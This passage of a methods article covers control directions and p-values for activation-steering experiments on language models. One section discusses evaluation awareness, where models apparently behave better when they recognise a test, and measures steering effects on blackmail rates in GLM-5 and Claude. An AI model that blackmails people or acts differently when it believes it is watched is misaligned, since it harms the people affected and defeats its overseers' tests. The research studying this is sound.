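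Suppose vᵀFv is 0.008 for the target and 0.0005 for a control. With c = 5, the target's divergence is ½ × 25 × 0.008 = 0.1, and the control's is about 0.006. At equal length, the target's divergence is 16 times the control's, and the control needs c = 20 to match it. The imbalance can also go the other way, as it did between Turner and colleagues' anger vector and their random one.

The expansion holds only for small interventions, but the matching does not depend on it, because Luo and colleagues measured κ directly during the search. The matching does depend on the number of tokens they averaged over (16) and on the choice of neutral prompts, since different prompts could rank the same directions differently. The prompts must also be unrelated to the behaviour, because matching the change in output on the test prompts would partly equalise the effect under study. Luo and colleagues caution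 that the method fixes an operating point rather than a dose, so one cannot predict the result at κ = 0.2 from the result at κ = 0.1.

Setting the same κ in advance for the target and the controls helps keep them exchangeable, because every direction then goes through the same search. If the researcher first tunes c for the target and then matches the controls to the target's divergence, the size of every control intervention depends on the target. Any such tuning should use different data from the final test.

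This method works less well for ablation. A researcher could scale up the component that an ablation removes until κ reaches the chosen value, but a random direction might need a factor of twenty or more. The activation would then have a large component of the opposite sign along that direction, much as it does when the researcher subtracts the target's length along u.

### Three kinds of control on the same interventions

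Raj's study shows how much the choice of control can alter the result. For each pairing of four models and seven behaviours, Raj chose a layer by its effect on the behaviour. Raj then chose the coefficient that gave the largest gain while keeping accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Steering in both directions gave 168 choices. Removing duplicates and choices that involved no steering left 109 distinct combinations, or operating points, which Raj froze before testing them on new prompts.

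Each operating point had 20 controls of each of three kinds:

- isotropic directions scaled to the target's length
- directions rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within each pair of examples, also scaled to the target's length
- isotropic directions with coefficients that brought the KL divergence on 48 unrelated prompts within 10% of the target's.

Against the target directions' average gain of 0.124 in the probability of the intended answer, the three kinds of control averaged about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003. By that measure they look interchangeable, but the share of operating points at which the target exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own controls differed considerably:

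| Model | Operating points | Mean effect of target | Above equal-length controls | Above label-shuffled controls | Above KL-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| All | 109 | 0.124 | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

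Matching the divergence instead of the length reduced the share from 96.3% to 84.4%. The targets' effects were the same in both comparisons, so the KL-matched controls must have had a wider spread, even though their average stayed close to zero. At about one operating point in eight, an apparent success against equal-length controls did not survive a fairer dose. Most did survive, which is good evidence that these steering effects were more than general disruption. The fall to 72.5% with shuffled labels has a different cause, since those controls had the same length as the equal-length ones but kept more of the structure of the data. (With only 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies close to the largest value, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive.)

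The search for a matching coefficient succeeded for at least 99% of the random directions in three of the models but for only 82% in Mistral. Studies should report such failures, because the unmatched directions may differ systematically from the rest.

### One dose or a whole curve

Even a perfectly matched comparison may give a different result at another intervention size. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait strengthened as the coefficient increased, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while the text became less coherent throughout. At a high coefficient, a target direction past its peak might do no better than a control direction whose effect is still rising.

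Small perturbations can also mislead. Models tend to change little until a perturbation passes a certain size, then respond sharply. Directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences, tend to have a lower threshold than random directions. Testing only one size between the two thresholds would show a large difference between the two kinds of direction, while testing a much smaller size would show almost none.

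*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which work in several steps and call tools, and found that the result depended heavily on the dose. A common summary is the ratio of the effect in agents to the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above one at some doses and below one at others. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.835, so the same direction could look ten times stronger in agents or somewhat weaker.

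Pinto instead fitted a curve to the effects at several doses and compared its midpoint, the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, this midpoint was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in agents. Pinto required at least five doses, spanning at least a fourfold range and lying on both sides of the midpoint. Pinto also ran at least five random directions of matched length at the same doses, and did not rely on the curve beyond the dose at which the target direction's results fell within the range of the random ones. In one model, the response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 but fell to −0.005 at 43, after the text had become incoherent, so the fitted midpoint was meaningless.

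A midpoint is a poor summary for random controls because many of them never produce a substantial effect and their curves have no clear maximum. To compute a p-value, researchers can use either the average or the largest effect over a fixed set of doses, provided that every control gets the same doses and the same calculation. Testing 100 controls at six doses takes 600 runs instead of 100. If that is too many, researchers can set two or three doses in advance by their divergence on neutral prompts and still see whether the target's advantage depends on one particular strength.

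## Choosing what the controls should preserve

Once the controls match the target in strength, the researcher still has to decide what kind of direction a control should be. Each rule for generating controls, or null family, leads to a different null hypothesis. The more the controls have in common with v, the more a significant result rules out:

| Null family | How to build one control | What it keeps | What a significant result rules out |
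|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Rescale a Gaussian vector | Only the strength of the intervention | v is an arbitrary direction |
| Principal-component subspace | Combine the top k components with Gaussian weights | The subspace where activations vary most | v is a typical direction in that subspace |
| Covariance-matched | Draw from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance | The variance along every axis | v is a typical direction of variation |
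| Label-shuffled | Swap labels within random pairs and recompute the direction | The examples and the procedure | The labels made no difference |
| Unrelated concept | Apply the procedure to prompts that differ in something else | The procedure and a real difference in meaning | Any meaningful contrast would do |
| Randomised network | Extract the direction from a copy of the model with random weights | The architecture and the text | Training contributed nothing |

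The families are ordered only roughly by strictness, and the last is a different kind of control because it changes the network instead of the direction.

### Controls that follow the activations

Isotropic controls don't reflect how a model's activations are distributed. In a wide model, the activations hardly vary along most directions, so training probably did little to make the later layers sensitive to those directions. A target direction computed from real activations may therefore have a larger effect than isotropic controls even if it is unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

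Principal-component controls, u = Ua / ‖Ua‖, remove part of this advantage by restricting every control to the span of the k directions along which the activations vary most. The choice of k matters because these controls weight those k components equally and exclude all the others. When k = d, they are the same as the isotropic controls.

Covariance-matched controls avoid this choice. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations at the layer being tested and z is a Gaussian vector, each control is

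u = Σ^½z / ‖Σ^½z‖.

Researchers can generate a vector with the right covariance without computing the matrix square root. They subtract the average activation from each stored activation, multiply each result by its own Gaussian random number, add up the products and rescale the sum.

Suppose d = 4,096 and ten directions share half of the variance equally, while the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. The variance of the activations is then about 100 times as large along a typical covariance-matched control as along a typical isotropic one. In an ablation, matching the covariance also brings the controls' dose closer to the target's, although it can make the controls' dose larger than the target's.

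Daniel (2024) showed how much the choice between these families can change a conclusion. Daniel shifted the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, along various directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, over about two million tokens. Each covariance-matched direction was the difference between two synthetic activations drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations. The subtraction cancels the mean, so this is the same family as the formula above. At equal length, these directions changed the output considerably more than isotropic ones did.

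This finding cast doubt on an earlier result about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Replacing activations with these reconstructions had changed GPT-2's output much more than adding isotropic errors of the same length, and researchers had described the reconstruction errors as pathological. At layer 6, the reconstructions changed the output about as much as covariance-matched errors did, though the comparison varied between layers. The autoencoders' individual feature directions had more effect than isotropic directions in every case, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched directions.

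Daniel also corrected a flaw in an earlier baseline, in which Stefan Heimersheim pushed each activation h towards a synthetic activation x. The direction x − h contains −h, so pushing along it partly deletes h. With this baseline, pushing towards real activations changed the output much more than pushing towards synthetic ones. The gap almost disappeared when Daniel used differences between two other activations, which do not contain −h. A control direction should therefore include the original activation only if the target direction does.

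### Shuffled labels in SteerCheck

Controls with shuffled labels come from the same examples and the same procedure as the target. Let δᵢ be the difference between the activations of the two members of pair i, with n pairs in all. The target v is the average of these differences, rescaled to length one. For each control, the researcher tosses a coin for every pair to get a sign εᵢ of +1 or −1, and computes

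w = (1/n) Σ εᵢδᵢ, u = w / ‖w‖.

A minus sign swaps the two labels in a pair. The control therefore keeps the prompts and how activations vary between them, but the labels no longer carry consistent information.

Luo and colleagues compared this family with two others in Qwen3-14B, at layer 28. Their target was an anti-sycophancy direction, intended to make the model less inclined to agree with a user regardless of the facts. The score was the model's preference between two answers, measured in logits and averaged over 128 test items. They drew 320 controls from each family and matched every direction on output divergence. The target changed the score by 4.232, and the controls compared with it as follows:

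| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls at or above the target | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with v | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The p-values include Holm's correction for testing against three families of controls. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, and the target passed against the first two families but narrowly failed against shuffled labels. Its effect was 80% larger than the 95th percentile of the isotropic controls, but only 3% larger than the 95th percentile of the label-shuffled controls.

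The principal-component controls have a typical cosine with v of √(s/8), where s is the share of v's squared length inside the subspace. A value of 0.338 implies that s is about 0.9, so v lay almost entirely in the span of the eight directions of greatest variation. Isotropic controls were therefore a poor match for this target.

Luo and colleagues also required an improvement among the items that responded worst. Their test used the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, which was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven items by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The target failed this test against all three families, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. The researchers had not established how often the test would detect a real improvement, so this failure is weak evidence that none exists.

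### Why shuffled directions still resemble the target

Random signs do not fully cancel the labelled difference, so the resulting direction can still be related to v. In the extreme case, every pair gives exactly the same difference δ. With 100 pairs, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about ten, so w is about a tenth as long as δ but still lies along the same line. Rescaling w to length one gives either v or −v. About half of the controls are then identical to v, and the p-value is about 0.5 however well v works.

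Real pairs agree less closely, and Luo and colleagues derive how much alignment to expect:

1. Let pᵢ = δᵢ·v be the part of each difference that lies along the target. The part of w along v is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ.
2. The signs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the standard deviation of this part is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs.
3. The products of different pairs' differences cancel on average, so the length of w is about rms(‖δᵢ‖)/√n.
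4. The cosine between w and v is the part along v divided by the length. Both contain √n, which cancels, and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖δᵢ‖).

A is the typical fraction of a pair's difference that lies along v. In the layer tested, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577 and about 40 times the spread of the isotropic controls.

Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem because the formula does not depend on n. With four times as many pairs, the remnant of v in w halves, but so does w, and rescaling w returns both to their previous size. Skipping the rescaling would not help either, because the controls would then be much weaker interventions than the target.

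Luo and colleagues calculated A for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using three sets of prompt pairs and two Qwen models. They then simulated 4,000 label-shuffled directions for each combination. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.979 and an average error of 0.075. The approximation gets worse when some pairs have much longer differences than others. Both models came from one developer, so other model families may show less alignment, but the derivation applies to any direction built from paired differences.

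A high A means that the pairs differ mainly along one axis, which is often what a researcher hopes to find, but it does not show that they differ in the same direction along that axis. If half of the pairs pointed one way and half the other, the labels would be meaningless, but v and its shuffled versions would still be copies of one another, up to sign. The length of the average difference distinguishes these cases, but rescaling discards it. A researcher can tell them apart by comparing the length of the original average with the lengths of the shuffled averages w before rescaling. This requires no further runs of the model, but it tests only whether the labels are consistent, not whether v affects behaviour.

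The same mechanism may partly explain why fewer of Raj's steering effects were distinguishable from label-shuffled controls than from isotropic ones. Raj built the shuffled controls in the same way, so they probably kept some of the target direction too.

### How the effect depends on alignment

Because Luo and colleagues could reconstruct all 960 controls from their random seed, they were able to compare each control's effect with its cosine to v. They grouped the controls by cosine and averaged the effects:

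| Average cosine with v | Average effect | Share of the target's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the target) | 4.23 | 100% |

The effect rises steeply near a cosine of zero and then levels off. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 (about 73° from v) had nearly three-quarters of v's effect. Their average effect, 3.07, is well above 2.349, the 95th percentile of the isotropic controls. Passing the isotropic test therefore shows that v has a larger effect than directions at right angles to it, but not that v is the best direction or close to the best.

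The flat top of the curve also explains why the label-shuffled family was hard to beat. A control needs only moderate alignment with v to produce nearly the same effect. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 within that family and 0.84 within the principal-component family. It was only 0.16 for isotropic controls because their cosines barely vary.

The isotropic controls alone had an average effect of 1.12, which is 26.5% of the target's 4.23. Any part of the effect that reverses when the direction's sign is flipped should average out over isotropic draws, so the 1.12 must come from a shift that a push in either direction tends to produce. Without controls, researchers would have attributed all 4.23 to the concept.

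Steering with v changed the score by 4.23, and steering with −v changed it by −3.90. The part of the effect that does not reverse with the sign is half the sum of these changes, or about 0.17. Most of the target's effect therefore depends on its direction, and general disturbance explains little of it. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 would be too simple a correction.

These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the curve could have a different shape at another layer. Luo and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main results. The groups mix families that differ in more than their cosines, so the curve describes only an association.

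### A valid test may distinguish very little

The overlap with v does not invalidate the label-shuffled p-value. A test is valid if it produces false positives no more often than its significance level allows. Here that depends on exchangeability, meaning that if the labels meant nothing, swapping the two members of any pair would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The original labelling would then be one of 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and v would be no more likely to rank first than the direction from any other pattern, whatever its cosines with the controls.

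The overlap limits which explanations the test can separate. The four label-shuffled controls with effects at least as large as v's had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with v, so they are poor evidence that unrelated directions work equally well. The adjusted p-value remains 0.0156, and the study still failed its preregistered test, but the failure does not show that the effect is nonspecific.

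Discarding controls that resemble the target too closely would break exchangeability, because the target would then determine which controls are kept. Luo and colleagues instead recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the p-value. Both can be computed from stored activations alone.

Another option is to balance the plus and minus signs. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues gave eight pairs in every block of sixteen a plus sign and eight a minus sign. If all pairs had the same difference, this would cancel it completely. However, v comes from the pattern in which every sign is plus, which a balanced draw can never produce. The simple argument that v's pattern is one of many equally likely ones therefore no longer applies, and the p-value needs another justification.

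Exchangeability can also be doubtful for reasons unrelated to geometry. In the pairs used to build the anti-sycophancy direction, the preferred answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Shuffling the labels mixes up the two words along with the concept, so v could have passed the test merely by being a direction for "No". A label-shuffled control tests whether the labels matter, but not which of the things that vary with them is responsible. Finding that out requires prompt pairs in which the word and the concept vary separately.

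### A direction that passed one control and failed another

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used covariance-matched and label-shuffled controls on the same intervention, and the two controls led to different conclusions. The study tested whether a language model uses whatever caused its answer when it later explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned it in their explanations.

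For each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh estimated the direction in which the activations moved when the cue named one option instead of the other. Eftekharizadeh then ablated that direction at the end of the question and measured the next-token probabilities just before the explanation began. An effect of 1 meant the ablation shifted these probabilities as much as changing the cue would.

Eftekharizadeh built a label-shuffled control by randomly renaming the options in each training item and estimating the directions again. The covariance-matched controls came from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations at the same site. The intervention was the same for both types of control and the target.

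In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated directions predicted the cue's influence on activations in new questions with an R² of 0.95. Ablating them had an effect of 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it exceeded the covariance-matched control in all three random seeds. However, the label-shuffled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the ablation effect. The result therefore failed Eftekharizadeh's preset criterion, which required the upper confidence limit of that share to be below 50%.

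Differences in dose do not explain the failure. The shuffled ablations removed components 0.83 to 1.04 times as long as the target's. The covariance-matched controls removed components about 1.9 times as long but had a smaller effect. If the study had used only a covariance-matched control, the direction would have seemed specific to the cue.

Eftekharizadeh treats the shuffled direction as containing no information about which option the cue named, but the geometry makes this doubtful. With at most seven options, the differences between option directions span at most six dimensions. Since R² was 0.95, nearly all the variation in the training differences lies in that subspace, and directions estimated from the same differences under false labels will mostly lie in it too. Two random directions in six dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.41, so ablating a shuffled direction may still remove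 some information about the cue. The result shows that the effect is not specific to the direction estimated for a given pair of options, but the subspace as a whole may still matter. Covariance-matched or isotropic six-dimensional subspaces would be a better control for testing this.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet Eftekharizadeh's criterion with a different intervention, which replaced the component along the direction with its value under the other cue. The edit along the target direction was about three times as large as the edits along the label-shuffled controls and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched controls. This difference in size could account for the target direction's advantage.

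### Directions from unrelated concepts

Label-shuffled controls come from contrasts with no consistent meaning, but researchers can also build controls from contrasts whose meaning is unrelated to the behaviour. These controls keep everything typical of a concept direction, including its tendency to lie where real activations vary. If v has a larger effect than many such controls, its effect depends on something more specific than being a concept direction. Shan's vector from the wrong pair of operations was one such control, and it had a far larger effect than random vectors of the same length.

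One use of this family concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic addressed this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers steered the model with contrasts such as that between statements that a scenario is fictional and that it is real, and the model then remarked less often that it was being evaluated.

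The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on the open-weight model GLM-5. The team published its results on LessWrong, but the details here come from Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The test scenario gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team added each steering vector at all layers at once and ran two general-ability benchmarks to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

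One control vector came from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". According to Smith, it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often stated that it was being evaluated. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

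One interpretation of these results is that the evaluation vector's effect is unspecific. At the strengths used, adding almost any contrast vector at every layer might change whether the model blackmails someone, whatever the vector was meant to represent. If so, a change in blackmail after steering would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

Alternatively, the book vector may not have been a neutral control. The difference between two sentences includes everything the model represents differently about them, and some of that may matter to the behaviour. The change in the model's remarks supports this reading, since it suggests that steering towards the top shelf increased evaluation awareness itself. The book vector and the evaluation vector could then both have changed blackmail through the model's belief that it was being tested. Evaluation awareness would still influence blackmail,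 but the evaluation vector would not be a uniquely good way to change it.

The effect reverses when the vector's sign is flipped, which is evidence against simple disruption, because general damage should push behaviour in the same direction whichever way the vector points. However, the reversal doesn't show that the vector's meaning matters, since a random direction's effect can reverse too.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller for some models or some kinds of control. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* describes steering tests of a Claude model in which one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rate of Claude Opus 4.5, while random controls and the other vectors had substantially smaller effects. In an informal replication of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, which the replicator called rushed, three contrast vectors lowered a model's agreeableness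 score from 77 to between 62 and 70, while the score with a Gaussian control was 78. Gaussian controls are much easier to beat than unrelated contrasts, so neither result conflicts with the one from GLM-5.

In GLM-5, a meaningful but unrelated contrast matched the evaluation vector's effect, which undermines a claim that the effect was specific. Evaluation awareness could still influence blackmail. Smith reports that the team thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real tendency to behave differently under evaluation, but that confirming this would take more work.

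Two further measurements would help decide between the readings. The researcher could compute the cosine between the two vectors at each layer, remove any overlap from the book vector and test it again. If the book vector no longer had an effect, the overlap was responsible. The researcher could also apply a probe for evaluation awareness after steering with the book vector, to check whether the model's internal state had changed even when the model didn't mention being tested.

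A study needs dozens of unrelated contrasts, chosen before anyone sees the results, to estimate how often such contrasts change blackmail this much. A p-value computed from them assumes that the target, if it had no special effect, could have been any one of them. This assumption is harder to defend than it is for randomly drawn directions, because a person chose the contrasts. Drawing topics at random from a large prepared list, and using the same number and length of sentences for each, would make it more plausible. If the target is averaged over hundreds of pairs, each control should be averaged over the same number.

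### Directions from a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. For language models, the paper's equivalent of the salmon is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If a method finds an equally convincing explanation in that copy, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

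The test applies the whole method to the trained network and to a set of randomised copies, then ranks the trained network's result among theirs. The paper uses it on probes, with 100 randomised copies in each experiment. Probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it was distinguishable only in BERT's middle layers.

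The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech and some of that information survives random layers. The comparison isolates what training added. In another experiment, on the small language model Pythia-160m, the paper keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them. The word vectors alone predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. By its final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random layers.

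Randomised networks are less suitable for testing an intervention. A random network produces meaningless text, so steering it can't increase refusal or blackmail, and a steering effect in the trained model would easily exceed the control's. A more informative control is a direction computed in the randomised network from the same prompts and added to the trained model at the same layer and strength.

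If all the weights are random, the randomised network's coordinates are unrelated to the trained network's, and the resulting direction should behave much like an isotropic control. Randomising only the layers and keeping the word vectors gives a more useful comparison, because the direction then mainly reflects which words occur in the two sets of prompts. If this direction steers the trained model as well as v does, the prompts' vocabulary may be enough to explain v's effect.

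The paper also lists alternatives that need less compute, such as randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained version of the model, or applying a random rotation to the activations. A uniformly random rotation applied only to v produces an isotropic random direction, so it adds nothing to that control. A partly trained version is more interesting for steering because it produces readable text and shares much of its structure with the final model. A direction taken from it can therefore show whether the behaviour depends on something the model learned late in training.

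## Turning control effects into a p-value, and how many controls it takes

Once the controls are chosen and matched in strength, the comparison at a single layer requires only counting the controls whose effect is at least as large as that of the tested direction. This count gives a valid p-value for any number of controls and any distribution of their effects. But a small p-value is impossible with few controls, and many studies use too few to support their intended conclusions.

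### The test step by step

1. Choose the layer, the test prompts and the statistic, which is the single number that summarises an intervention's effect. Most studies use the average change in the score over the prompts.
2. Decide whether only an increase counts as evidence, only a decrease, or either.
3. Set K, then measure the statistic for the target and for all K controls on the same prompts.
4. Count the controls whose effect is at least as extreme as the target's, and call this number b.
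5. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value, p = (b + 1)/(K + 1).

The second step can change the p-value substantially. In the earlier refusal example, a target effect of +4 gave p = 3/11, or 0.27, because only increases counted. If changes in either direction count, the researcher ranks the effects by size, ignoring their signs. The controls at −6 and −4 then count too, and p = 5/11, or 0.45. Choosing the matching one-sided test after seeing the sign of the target's effect roughly doubles the rate of false positives.

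Ranking by size works well when the controls' effects centre on zero, but they often don't. The isotropic controls that Luo and colleagues ran raised the score by 1.12 on average, so a fall in the score would have to be more unusual than a rise to reach the same rank. A safer two-sided test computes the p-value for an increase and the p-value for a decrease, then doubles the smaller one, which also doubles the smallest possible p-value. Another option is to subtract the average of all K + 1 effects, including the target's, from every effect before ranking. Subtracting only the controls' average is slightly unfair, because each control contributes to that average and the target does not.

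Ties are common when the score is a count. With 50 prompts, the number of refusals can take only 51 values. The formula counts a tied control against the target, which makes the test a little conservative.

### Why the formula adds one

The obvious estimate of the p-value is b/K, the fraction of controls that match or beat the target. When no control does, this estimate is zero, which would mean that an ordinary direction could never have produced the result. No finite number of random draws can establish that, as Phipson and Smyth argued in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010).

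The p-value formula adds one to both b and K because it counts the target among the draws. If the target is no different from a random direction, it is equally likely to hold any of the K + 1 ranks, so it lands in the top b + 1 with probability (b + 1)/(K + 1). A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 will therefore get a false positive at most 5% of the time.

The estimate b/K gives no such guarantee. With 20 controls, b/K is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. An ordinary direction ranks in the top two of 21 with probability 2/21, so the actual false positive rate is 9.5%. With ten controls, an ordinary direction gets an estimate of zero with probability 1/11. An estimate of zero passes any threshold, even after correcting for multiple tests, because multiplying it by the number of tests still gives zero.

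Comparing the target with a percentile of the controls has a similar weakness. Raj used the 97.5th percentile of 20 controls, which most software interpolates to about halfway between the largest and second-largest control. An ordinary direction would exceed that threshold between 4.8% and 9.5% of the time, not 2.5%.

### The smallest p-value a study can obtain

When no control matches the target, p = 1/(K + 1), and no effect, however large, can make it smaller:

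| Controls (K) | Smallest possible p | Most controls that may match the target if p is to be at most 0.05 | With no matches, largest plausible share of directions as good as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Cannot reach 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.167 | Cannot reach 0.05 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.091 | Cannot reach 0.05 | 26% |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 | 3.0% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 15 | 0.93% |
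| 999 | 0.0010 | 49 | 0.30% |

The last column answers a different question from the p-value. Let q be the share of all directions in the null family whose effect is at least as large as the target's. All K controls fall short of the target with probability (1 − q)^K. The largest q that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K),

which is roughly 3/K once K is 20 or more. For K = 20 it is 0.139. A study with 20 controls, none of which matches the target, can report p = 1/21, or 0.048, and still be unable to rule out that 14% of directions work as well as the target. The two numbers are compatible. The p-value limits how often an ordinary direction would pass the test, while q describes how rare the target's effect is.

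Testing against several null families raises the number of controls required. Luo and colleagues began with 100 controls per family, but they planned to test three families at a threshold of 0.01 with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. The smallest corrected value was therefore 3/101, or about 0.03, and no effect could have passed. For m tests at a threshold α, the smallest p-value can reach the threshold only if

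K ≥ m/α − 1,

which gives 299 controls in this case. A simulation of the test's power led Luo and colleagues to the same minimum. (Since 3/300 is exactly 0.01 and their rule required a value below 0.01, the strict minimum is 300.) They used 320.

The same limit applies to any p-value from random resampling. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's activations predict what kind of event comes next in a story it is writing. One secondary analysis made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001. For any comparison to be significant, Holm's correction required the smallest of the 1,300 p-values to be at most 0.0000385. Jung and colleagues noticed that no comparison could have met this threshold, and they presented the results as descriptive.

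In their case, 25,999 resamples would have been enough, and resampling stored results takes little compute. Each additional control direction takes far more, because the model has to process every test prompt again. This extra compute is the main reason some researchers pool controls from several layers to get below the limit.

### How many controls to run

The formula m/α − 1 gives the smallest number of controls with which a study can succeed, but success may take more controls to become likely. Suppose 3% of directions do at least as well as the target, which would therefore pass a one-sided test at 0.05 with unlimited controls. With 19 controls, the target passes only if none of them matches it, which happens 56% of the time. With 99 controls, it can pass with up to four matches, and it does so 82% of the time. With 499 controls, it passes 99% of the time.

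A result close to the threshold also requires more controls. The observed share of controls that match the target has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/K), where q is the true share and K is the number of controls. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of q takes about 475 controls if q is 5%, and about 2,500 if q is 1%.

The verdict of the label-shuffled test in SteerCheck could have changed with a different random set of controls. Four of the 320 controls matched or beat the target, a share of 1.25% with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 3.2%. Because both other families gave the smallest possible p-value, the label-shuffled family would have passed with two such controls instead of four. If the true share is 1.25%, about a quarter of new sets of 320 controls would contain two or fewer that match or beat the target. The negative verdict stands under the study's preset rules, but the result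 is best read as borderline.

Researchers need to fix K before looking at the results. Someone who adds controls until p falls below 0.05 is running a series of tests and reporting the best one. If compute is limited, a valid alternative is to stop once a preset number of controls, say ten, have matched the target. If this takes n controls, the p-value is exactly 10/n, because an ordinary target needs at least n controls to reach ten matches only if it ranks in the top ten when pooled with the first n − 1 controls, which has probability 10/n. An ordinary target might reach ten matches after 25 controls, giving p = 0.4 and avoiding hundreds of runs. If the researcher reaches a preset maximum number of controls first, the usual formula applies.

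### Fitting a normal curve to a few controls

With ten controls, ranking can give a p-value no lower than 0.091. Fitting a normal distribution to the controls instead can give one that looks much stronger. For example, if the target's effect lies 2.5 standard deviations above the controls' average, a normal table gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012.

Much of that apparent strength comes from treating the average and standard deviation of ten numbers as exact. Even if the effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The target would then lie between 1.4 and 3.6 true standard deviations from the average, and the p-value could range from 0.17 to 0.0003.

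A small change to the calculation accounts for this uncertainty. Let T be the target's effect, and let m and s be the average and standard deviation of the K control effects.

1. Under the null hypothesis, T is a new draw from the same normal distribution, with variance σ².
2. The average m has variance σ²/K, so T − m has variance σ²(1 + 1/K).
3. Dividing by the estimate s instead of the unknown σ turns the normal distribution into a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom:

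t = (T − m) / (s√(1 + 1/K)).

With K = 10 and a target 2.5 standard deviations out, t = 2.5/√1.1 = 2.38, and the two-sided p-value is 0.041. This is more than three times the figure from the normal table. The gap closes as K grows:

| Controls (K) | Normal table | t-based value | Smallest p from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
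| 50 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.020 |

The t-based value still assumes that the control effects are normally distributed. This is reasonable for small additions of isotropic directions, because the effect is then roughly proportional to the component of u along one fixed vector. Any one component of a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost exactly normal. The assumption is poor for ablation if the effect depends on the square of that component. In that case, 3.3% of controls would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.6% for a normal distribution.

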